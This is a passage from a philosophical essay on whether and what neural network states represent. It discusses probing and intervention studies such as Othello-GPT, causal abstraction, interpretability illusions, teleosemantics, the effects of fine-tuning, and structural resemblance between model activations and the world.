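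- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories can refine, not as a strict definition. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. An ordinary part-of-speech probe tests whether the model's internal states carry information about parts of speech.

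To test for use, the researcher edits the activation so that it carries less information about the word's part of speech and the same information about everything else. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the activation, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for them. Let $h$ be the original activation and $h'$ the edited one. For every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the property, and every plausible probe $g_Y$ for any other property, the edit should satisfy

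$$H(g_Z(h')) > H(g_Z(h)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(h')\big) \approx 0$$

The first condition is that the probe's predictions become less certain, and the second is that predictions about other properties barely change. If both hold and the model's output gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the removed information. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about number should move both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably disturbed something other than number.

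To test for misrepresentation, the researcher makes the opposite edit, changing the activation for "waltzes" until the probes predict "noun" and again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation was misrepresenting the word.

This test partly addresses the disjunction problem, because the task supplies a standard of correctness. If an edit from "dog" to "horse" improves the system's answers about the dimly lit horse, the original state was an error. That judgment depends on the task, which Harding leaves the researcher to specify. If the task were only to detect four-legged animals, the same edit would not improve the system's answers.

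In practice, researchers can control for only a limited number of other properties. Two properties may also be so closely correlated in the training data that no edit changes one without the other. Harding accepts that in such cases it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

A network's use of a state also comes in degrees. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. A sparse autoencoder yielded fifteen features that were much more active when a particular name was the answer. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.7 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next tokens. The right name's average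 lead was 3.73 logits, and with all fifteen features removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. These features seem to meet the use criterion, since removing them has the expected kind of effect, but the model can do without them, presumably because the information also reaches the output by other routes.

The effects of Munigety's features also weakened considerably when the prompts changed, even where the features remained active on the same names. Joshi and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such effects in the case of refusals. If an edit makes a model refuse more requests, researchers can conclude that editing that part of the model changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

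### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman accepts most of Harding's approach but drops the misrepresentation criterion. On Yetman's account, a system's internal state represents something if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances.

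Yetman's account also avoids tying representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from the railway station to a shopping centre, and how they get between any other two points in the city. We would lose this explanation if we could only say that the map represents Toronto relative to one journey.

Harding introduces the misrepresentation criterion to explain why systems fail. The objection is that inaccuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. A driver who always holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by keeping to them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state, even though nobody can know something false.

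Such counterexamples count against the claim that accuracy guarantees success, but they do not show that a state could represent something without being able to be wrong about it. The map in the highway example can be wrong, since it misrepresents the side streets. Likewise, a state that counts as knowledge could have been a false belief if the world had been different.

Yetman could reply that the four conditions only have to pick out which states are representations, and that the possibility of error can follow from them. But they include no rule for telling when a state is in error. The feature that is active on dogs and dimly lit horses might meet all four conditions whether its content is "dog" or "dog or dimly lit horse". The conditions may be enough to establish whether a network represents anything, but a researcher who wants to know what it represents also needs some account of error.

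### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of the use view uses Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

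Othello-GPT learned to continue these lists, and Yetman reports that at its best 99.99% of its moves were legal. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree. The retrained model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, many of which went through positions it could not have seen.

The probes that read the board with an error rate of 1.7% were non-linear. Linear probes for black, white and empty did much worse, misclassifying about a fifth of the squares or more, so the worry remained that the non-linear probes were computing the board themselves.

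Li and colleagues therefore chose a square and adjusted the model's activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state, then made similar adjustments at later layers. If the model uses the board state decoded by the probe, its next move should be legal on the board with the changed square, even though the moves in its input still lead to the original board. Over 1,000 tests, the average number of errors in the model's predicted moves fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are especially informative because the model could not have been recalling a game that led to them.

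This is close to the kind of edit Harding describes. Accidental changes to other squares would often have made the predicted moves wrong, so Li and colleagues did not need a separate probe for every side effect.

### "Black" or "mine"

In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes could read the board after all. They trained the probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With this coding, linear probes reached about 99% accuracy in the later layers. Edits also became simpler, because moving the activation along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" was enough to flip a disc. This worked about as well as the earlier method.

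The coding matters because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then

$$c = m \times t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A black disc has $m = 1$ on black's turns and $m = -1$ on white's, so over a whole game $m$ alone gives no clue to the colour. Nor can any weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ separate the black cases from the white ones. A non-linear probe can multiply the two, which explains why it succeeded where the linear probe failed.

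Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between coding discs as black or white and coding them as "mine" or "yours", so the information in a state can't show which coding the network uses. A single edit can't show this either, because on black's turn a change from "mine" to "yours" is also a change from black to white. We have to compare edits across both players' turns. If a direction represented black, adding it should make a disc black whoever is about to move. Adding the direction that Nanda and colleagues found makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's, so the direction fits "mine" better. This may be because legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, in the same way for both colours.

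The choice of content also affected what researchers concluded about the vehicle. As long as they looked for black and white, the model seemed to store the board in a complicated non-linear form. The word "mine" still goes beyond the evidence if it suggests that the model thinks of itself as a player. "Belongs to whoever moves next" would fit the experiments equally well.

### Challenges to the board model

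Later work has questioned how much of a board model Othello-GPT has. A 2024 research post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reported that many of its neurons follow narrow rules, such as "if this move was played and these neighbouring squares are occupied, then this line of discs has flipped". The model may therefore piece the board together from many local rules rather than apply one general procedure for flipping discs. Later layers could still use the resulting board states, but there is less reason to expect those states to be right in unusual positions.

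In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues raised a more direct challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained models on Othello moves and tested how they generalised from small amounts of data on new tasks. The models tended to treat different boards as alike if the same next moves were legal on both. When a model reconstructed a board incorrectly, the reconstruction often had the same legal next moves as the real board.

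A probe can still recover the full board from a model like this, so on the informational view the content is still the full board. But if the model uses only the information that determines which moves are legal next, a use theorist has reason to assign a coarser content than "the state of the board". The editing experiments do not rule this out, because they also measure success by which moves are legal next. Different tasks may also use different parts of the same information, and in such cases it looks reasonable to make representation relative to a task, as Harding does.

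### Causal abstraction

Editing one square tests one state, but researchers often want to test a claim about a whole procedure, such as that a network adds three numbers by first computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an account of what would make such a claim true.

They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation $\tau$ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a matching $\omega$ from edits on the network to edits on the algorithm, such that for every edit $i$ that the matching covers,

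$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. Editing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching edit to the algorithm and running it.

The usual edit is an interchange intervention, which swaps in a value from another input, as Huang and colleagues did with single neurons. Suppose the network outputs 6 for the base input 1, 2, 3 and 15 for the source input 4, 5, 6, and a researcher thinks that one state holds $a+b$. On the source input, that state should hold 9. If the researcher copies it into the base run, where $c$ is still 3, the network should output $9+3=12$.

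One correct answer is weak evidence that the state holds $a+b$, because a state holding $b+c$ would also give $1+11=12$ after the swap. Changing the source to 4, 5, 9 separates the two hypotheses. A state for $a+b$ still leads to 12, but a state for $b+c$ leads to $1+14=15$. Researchers therefore run many pairs and report the share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that if the algorithm passes, the network's state inherits its content from the algorithm's variable. On this view, the state represents $a+b$ because it has the same causal relations as the variable for $a+b$. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and set aside explaining that content as a separate problem.

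The account must also allow for error. Suppose the network's state for $a+b$ is correct except when the inputs are 7 and 8, when it takes the value that normally goes with 14. Intuitively, the network misrepresents this sum. But it perfectly matches a different algorithm, which adds the two numbers except that it gives 14 for 7 and 8, and under that algorithm there is no mistake. This is a version of the disjunction problem, with a rule in place of a list of causes. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation seems to require preferring a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. They suggest that simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better, or that the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it.

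Harding sees another difficulty in using swaps to detect misrepresentation. A swap shows what would have happened if the state had been as it was on some other input. To conclude that the original state was wrong, one has to assume that the state on the other input was right.

### Learning where to swap

The test requires knowing which part of the activation to swap, and a network may not keep each quantity in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons hold $s = a+b$ and $c$ in mixed form:

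$$n_1 = 0.8s - 0.6c \qquad n_2 = 0.6s + 0.8c$$

The base input 1, 2, 3 gives the activations $(0.6,\ 4.2)$, and the source input 4, 5, 6 gives $(3.6,\ 10.2)$. If the later layers decode $s$ and $c$ correctly and add them, replacing the base's $a+b$ with the source's should give $9+3=12$. Swapping in the source's value for the first neuron gives 6.6, and doing the same for the second gives 14.4, so a researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that the network has no state for $a+b$. But projecting the activations onto the direction $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ gives $s$ exactly. Swapping only the part along that direction gives $(5.4,\ 7.8)$, which the later layers decode as $s=9$ and $c=3$ and add to get 12.

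Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other co-authors developed, learns such directions from examples. It looks for a rotation $R$ of the activation space, so that the quantity of interest lies along the first $k$ rotated axes. The edited activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top M R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $M$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The method leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

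Geiger and colleagues describe its use on a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of objects and must determine whether they show the same relation, such as both pairs matching or neither matching. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not align the intermediate checks with sets of neurons, but the algorithm did align with the network after they rotated its activations.

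### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that a learned direction can pass this kind of test even though the network doesn't normally use it. One example is a small network that takes a number $x$ and has three hidden neurons with the values $(x,\ 0,\ x)$. Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it returns $x$. The first neuron carries information about $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends on $x$ only through the third.

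Swapping along the direction that runs equally through the first two neurons, with $x=3$ as the base and $x=5$ as the source, adds 1 to each of these neurons, changing $(3,\ 0,\ 3)$ to $(4,\ 1,\ 3)$. The output becomes $2\times 1+3=5$ because the swap uses information from the first neuron, which the rest of the network ignores, to activate the second, which is otherwise inactive. The result is the same as if the direction held the number that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported cases in real language models, including GPT-2 on the name-completion task that Munigety studied.

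One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, then repeat the swap. In the small network, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero on both inputs, so the effect disappears.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in 2024 that this criterion is too broad. They argued that explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable can also count as illusions under it. They also attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point has some merit. In GPT-2's MLP layers, the hidden activation is four times as long as the output, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions don't affect later layers. Most directions in that activation will therefore have a large part that has no effect, whether or not the rest is useful.

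The small network still poses a problem for the use view, which is about what a network does with the states it actually enters. The swap set the second neuron to 1, a value it never has on any input, so the result shows what the network would do in a state it never enters. A swap is better evidence of use if the edited activation resembles those that occur in ordinary runs, and if the swap also works on inputs that weren't used to find the direction.

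### Matching any network to any algorithm

Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for the task if they may transform the activation space with any reversible map, however complicated, and not just rotations. As Geiger and colleagues summarise the assumptions, the network must give the right outputs, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and lose almost no information from one layer to the next.

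The last assumption is important, as the sum illustrates. A network might add $b$ and $c$ first and then add $a$. Before it has added anything, its activation holds the three numbers separately, and a researcher can rotate this activation so that one axis measures $a+b$ and another measures $a-b$. If the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and replaces the value on the first axis with the value from a run on 4, 5, 6, then $a+b$ becomes 9 while $a-b$ stays at −1, so $a$ is now 4 and $b$ is 5. The network computes $5+3=8$, adds 4 and outputs 12. This is the output that the test for $(a+b)+c$ requires, although the network never computes $a+b$. One layer later, when only $a$ and $b+c$ remain, no swap could pass the test for every pair of inputs, because $a+b$ can no longer be recovered.

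Here the map is an ordinary rotation because addition is simple. For harder algorithms, a sufficiently flexible map can do computation that the network itself doesn't do, much as a powerful probe can. Sutter and colleagues reported that such maps achieved perfect scores on the name-completion task for language models with random weights, which could not perform the task. Geiger and colleagues point out that in other experiments such maps were very hard to find, even with multi-layer reversible networks.

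Allowing only simple maps would not fully solve this problem, because a simple map was enough to produce the misleading result for the sum. Researchers already impose this limit when they use only rotations, on the grounds that later layers can easily read information along a direction. The limit could also exclude real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store a sequence of symbols using a direction for each symbol's identity and a magnitude for its position. They knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, though this may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

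Another proposal is to count a match only if it fits an independent account of what the states represent. That would rule out many contrived maps, but then the use view could no longer explain content by causal role alone.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept that the contrived matches are implementations in a minimal sense, and to deny that they explain much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in untested cases. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, if the task is to decide whether a price falls between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A model that applies the same procedure to the new case should answer correctly, but a map that depends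 on accidents of the original examples is unlikely to help predict whether it will.

Prediction does not always settle what a state represents. In the network that adds $b$ and $c$ first, the misleading swap works for all numbers, so testing new numbers would not reveal the problem, and researchers would have to compare layers. The standard also depends on which new cases matter. If one researcher cares only about prices in dollars and another about prices in any currency, they could have equally good reasons for assigning different contents to the same state.

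## Whether models trained on text represent words or the world

Geiger and colleagues assume that a network's inputs and outputs mean something. A language model's inputs and outputs are strings of text. If nothing connects those strings to what people use them to talk about, a state that helps turn one string into another may represent only words and their patterns, even if it passes the tests for whether the network uses it.

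### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave this worry its best-known form in 2020. Williams retells their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting patterns and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself, imitating the other's messages. The octopus has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

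Their conclusion was about understanding language, but the argument can also be applied to internal states. Its first premise is then that the model has contact only with text, in both training and use. Its second is that a state can represent a thing only if the system has the right kind of contact with that thing.

Much depends on which kinds of links to the world count. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because other people have told them about it. Text also carries information about the world. For instance, people tend to report events in the order in which they happened, so the order of clauses carries some information about the order of events. But *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes how people can also encounter many things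 directly, whereas a text model's links to the world always run through somebody's words. Williams adds that these links are loose, since people constantly use words for things that are absent, past, possible or fictional.

Suppose we grant that the links are good enough, and that a state inside a model carries information about coconuts. It carries that information by way of the word "coconut", so it carries information about the word as well, and the informational view gives no reason to pick one over the other. Accounts based on function and on structure both promise to choose between them. (Whether a model's words inherit their reference from the people who used them is a separate matter, for the next section.)

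### What a state is for

Teleological theories of content, often called teleosemantics, hold that what a state represents depends on its function. An item's function is usually understood as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin. A damaged gland still has this function even if it can no longer secrete anything. A function is therefore a standard that an item can fail to meet, and theories based on causes alone lack such a standard.

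Dretske, who had earlier explained content by information, proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan's 1984 version gives more weight to the parts of the system that use the state, and to the conditions under which those parts did their job in the past. In the frog's case, selection preserved the habit of snapping at small, dark, moving things because many of them were flies, and flies fed the frog. Moving black discs never did, so a frog that snaps at one has failed. This rules out the reading on which the frog's detector represents any small, dark, moving thing. History is less helpful in deciding between "fly" and "frog food", because flies made a difference by being food. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, allows either description.

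Donald Davidson described the standard counterexample in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy, called Swampman, walks and talks like anyone else, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, his internal states have no content, even though they do everything an ordinary person's states do. Many people find this hard to accept.

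Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models, yet on a strict historical view only the trained model's states would represent anything. On this view, interpretability researchers need to know how the weights came about, as well as the weights and activations themselves, to determine what a model's states represent.

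According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but says he can soon acquire some. As Swampman deals with his surroundings and learns from feedback, some of his dispositions become stable because they lead to success, and the states that guide this successful behaviour come to have content. Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a disposition in this way: natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual system, and learning from feedback. The random copy of a language model would need further training to acquire content, since the weights of most models stay fixed in ordinary use.

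Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts a single set of weights in small steps rather than choosing among competing copies, so it is not selection in a biologist's sense. But several philosophers had already loosened the selection requirement for other reasons. David Papineau allows functions that come from learning, and Justin Garson argues that it is enough for some items to persist while others do not, even if none of them reproduces. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the training of language models satisfies the requirement. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, notes that a model's purposes can also be traced back to biology, because evolution shaped the people who designed the algorithm that trained the model, but it does not consider this link necessary for meaning.

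If training can supply functions, we have to ask what it selects for.

### What predicting text selects for

In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. No fact about the world appears in this quantity, except through its effect on the text.

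Williams illustrates the point by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears of it for a while, and people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Suppose pretraining continues during this period. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 each time the old sentence appears in the training text. A model whose predictions reflect the move, and which gives "Warsaw" only 0.05, has a loss of 3.00. Training will push the second model back towards the false answer.

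*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the states of models with only this kind of training represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words tend to appear together). Williams agrees that the task of such a model as a whole is to predict likely text, but does not draw the same conclusion about its parts. To continue a passage by someone with a poor grasp of geography, a model might first work out the correct capital and then switch to a wrong one. The intermediate state would be about geography even though the final output is judged only as a prediction. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training objective that it only predicts tokens.

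The frog example supports this reply up to a point. Natural selection rewards reproduction, but the frog's detector represents flies (or food) rather than reproduction, because responding to flies helped frogs reproduce. Similarly, a model's internal state might track capital cities because doing so helped the model predict text.

But a fly feeds the frog regardless of what anyone believes about flies, whereas Warsaw affects the training loss only through what people write about it. If all the text had contained the same error, a state that tracked the text would have lowered the loss and a state that tracked the facts would have raised it. So the pattern in the text explains why training kept the state. For facts that reach a model only through what people write, this seems to me a strong reason to prefer the 2026 paper's verdict, at least on a theory that makes content depend on selection.

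Board games may be an exception. The moves in Othello-GPT's training games never conflict with the board, so nothing in its training history favours the view that its states track patterns of moves rather than positions of discs. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that in a case like this, prediction alone can give states the function of tracking something other than text. More speculatively, they suggest that a prompt might also give states a function for as long as it lasts. For example, if a prompt contains a few colour words with their numerical codes and a request for the code for another colour, the standard for a correct answer depends on what that colour is like. The model's states might then have a function relative to that standard.

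### What human ratings add

Chatbot developers train their models further after pretraining. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

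Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of their paper, sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world: it must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Training on text meets the first condition indirectly. Fine-tuning meets the second, they argue, because raters who care about truth prefer answers that match the facts, so the states that survive are those that help produce such answers. A fine-tuned model that gives a false answer has therefore failed at one of its functions. It can have that function without succeeding often. Prey animals raise many false alarms, because missing a predator harms them much more than a false alarm does, but their alarm states are still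 about predators.

Williams similarly concludes that pretraining cannot detect when a likely answer is false, whereas fine-tuning selects against false answers because they are false.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees about what fine-tuning selects for, arguing that it redirects the model's states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. If the raters share a misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra", and the training will reinforce the states that lead to "Sydney". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model has then learned to misrepresent the capital, while on the 2026 paper's account it correctly represents what people believe.

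Choosing between the fact and the rater's belief resembles Fodor's problem about the chain of causes from a dog to a brain state. Here the chain runs from the fact to the rater's belief, the ranking, the reward model's score and finally the adjustment of the weights. Every link helps explain why a state survived. If we choose the belief because it is nearer to the model than the fact is, we should apparently prefer the ranking to the belief, and the reward model's score to both. But when a rater looks up an answer before ranking it, the fact clearly affects which states survive.

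When a child calls a fox a dog, parents correct the child based on their own beliefs, but nobody concludes that the child's word "dog" stands for the parents' beliefs about dogs. This suggests that a standard applied by a human judge need not be about the judge. A critic can answer that the child, unlike a model trained only on text, also meets dogs. Cojocariu (2026) gives a version of this answer in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, arguing that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures without language, which selection tested on tasks such as feeding and fleeing. On this view, because raters test a language model on whether its words are adequate, the model's history is connected to the world only through the raters' history.

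A model forms most of its internal states during pretraining, and fine-tuning only adjusts them, but on some theories of function, recent selection overrides earlier selection. A penguin's flippers, for example, descend from wings that evolved for flight but no longer have that function. Similarly, a state that first arose because it helped predict text could acquire a new function if fine-tuning kept it because it helped produce true answers. This would have to hold for each state separately, and a state that made no difference to the rated answers would keep its old function or have none. The proposal therefore can't show that a fine-tuned model's states are in general about the world.

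The 2026 paper denies that a model would be incompetent if its states were about human beliefs. It argues that a model's states need not be about the world for the model to be competent in matters concerning the world, at least where understanding is concerned.

### Content by resemblance

Another objection to the octopus argument is based on structure. The octopus knows how signals relate to one another, and these relations may resemble the relations among the things the signals stand for. Some researchers, including Anders Søgaard, use this idea to argue that text alone can give a model's states content about the world.

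On a street map, the points for three shops stand in roughly the same arrangement as the shops. More exactly, let $X$ be a set of vehicles with a relation $R$ among them, and let $Y$ be a set of things with a relation $S$ among them. A mapping $f$ from $X$ to $Y$ preserves structure if, for every pair of vehicles,

$$R(x_1, x_2) \iff S(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

The two relations can be quite different. For example, the vehicles might be a model's activations for city names, where $R$ is "lies further along a certain direction" and $S$ is "is further north than". Philosophers have often required the mapping to be an isomorphism, which pairs each vehicle with a different thing. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, now prefers a homomorphism, which is weaker and allows several vehicles to stand for the same thing. This suits language models, because their activations for "New York" and "NYC" may differ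 but should map to the same city.

Place cells in the rat hippocampus are a well-studied biological example. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The pattern of joint activity therefore mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal before the animal sets off.

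### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that structure alone does almost nothing to link a representation to the world, because it is too easy to find. Four cities can be paired one-to-one with any four vectors in 24 ways. For any of these pairings, we can define a relation $R$ that holds between two vectors whenever the city paired with the first is north of the city paired with the second. The pairing then preserves "north of" by definition. In the same way, the same four vectors can mirror four sisters in order of age, or any other structure with four members.

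The problem remains, at least in part, even if we exclude $R$ as only a list of pairs and count only natural relations, such as how far activations extend along a direction. Suppose a small network has the following three-dimensional activations for four city names.

| City | Activation | Latitude | Letters in name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (0, 0, 0) | 59.9 | 4 |
| Berlin | (1, 0, 0) | 52.5 | 6 |
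| Rome | (0, 1, 0) | 41.9 | 4 |
| Cairo | (0, 0, 1) | 30.0 | 5 |

The activations contain no geographical information, since each city is just at a different corner. But if we take the dot product of each activation with $(-7.4,\ -18.0,\ -29.9)$ and add 59.9, we get all four latitudes exactly. Using $(2,\ 0,\ 1)$ and adding 4 gives the number of letters in each name. Other directions and constants would give the cities' populations or bus fares. In general, we can choose a direction and a constant in $d$ dimensions to fit any values at $d+1$ points exactly, unless the points happen to lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, and the activations of language models have thousands of dimensions.

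The standard safeguard against an accidental fit is to test the direction on names that played no part in choosing it. If the direction for latitude puts Athens between Rome and Cairo, and does as well with hundreds of other new names, the fit is very unlikely to be accidental. Newman's objection still shows that a match needs something besides structure to give it content, though it doesn't show that every reported match is an accident. Even in a careful study, the researchers know that a certain activation belongs with Rome because they gave the model the word "Rome", not because they compared structures.

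### Colour, space and time

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with the colours themselves. They gave prompts containing words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which had learned only from text. For the colours, they used CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look.

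One way to compare two spaces like these is to look only at the distances between pairs of points. If red is closer to orange than to green in the colour space, the activation for "red" should be closer to that for "orange" than to that for "green". Twenty colour words give 190 pairs, so one can calculate how well the 190 distances in one space agree with those in the other. Another way is to fit a linear map from one space to the other. Abdou and colleagues used both methods and, as Williams reports, found a modest but statistically significant match.

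In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed language models some colour words with the matching red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of other colour words. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, did well. Patel and Pavlick also described simple grid worlds in text and gave the models a few examples of direction words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could generalise from these to new worlds and to directions missing from the examples, even when the researchers rotated the world, but the smaller models could not.

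The best-known study of real places and dates is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They gave existing models, Llama 2 and Pythia, the names of places and events, and trained linear probes to read off locations and dates from the activations. (Williams describes them as training the language models too, which would have made the result less surprising because the models would have had special practice with places and dates.) Events tended to lie in chronological order along a direction in activation space, and something similar held for places. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues had found that various language models encoded the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border, better than chance. Larger models did better.

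These results refute the claim that models trained on text have no internal structure resembling the world's. They do not yet show that the states are about the world, because the text has a similar structure. Writers mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones, and may use the words for similar colours in similar contexts. A model whose states matched only these patterns in the text would still resemble the map and the colour space to some degree. Williams therefore asks whether the states' match with the world or their match with the text, if either, helps explain what the model can do.

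### Whether the model uses the match

Most philosophers who explain content by structural match require the system to use that match to perform some task. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this requirement into two questions: whether the relations among the internal states affect the system's processing, and whether its success depends on how well those relations match the ones outside the system.

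The neurons in a brain may differ slightly in hue, and some mapping might match their hues to, say, the heights of the owner's friends. But nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron, so the hues represent nothing. Distances between activations are a better candidate for representation, at least in a transformer. As Mallory points out, the attention part of each layer computes a measure of how closely activations at different positions align, so relations between activations affect later processing. Older recurrent networks, which compress all the input so far into a single running state, have no operation that compares activations in this way.

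In 2024, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found language models that rely on one such relation. They gave a model the example that France's capital is Paris and asked for Poland's. At certain layers the network added a particular vector to its activation, which changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then extracted the vector and added it while the model was processing other countries. This often changed the answer to the right capital, or at least moved it in that direction. "China" became "Beijing", for example, and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". In 37% of cases the vector had no effect. So the step from a country to its capital is sometimes a fixed step in activation space that later layers respond to.

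For the second question, Williams imagines that the distances in some part of a frog's brain happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those distances, they don't explain how it catches flies. A language model's case is harder, because both the geography and the statistics of the text could plausibly explain its success. Yida Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probes associated with a city's true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped a little.

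Williams has two reservations about this evidence. Both models had only been pretrained, so their success should be measured by how well they predict text, but the researchers measured whether the answers were true. The researchers also did not compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations match the statistics of the text.

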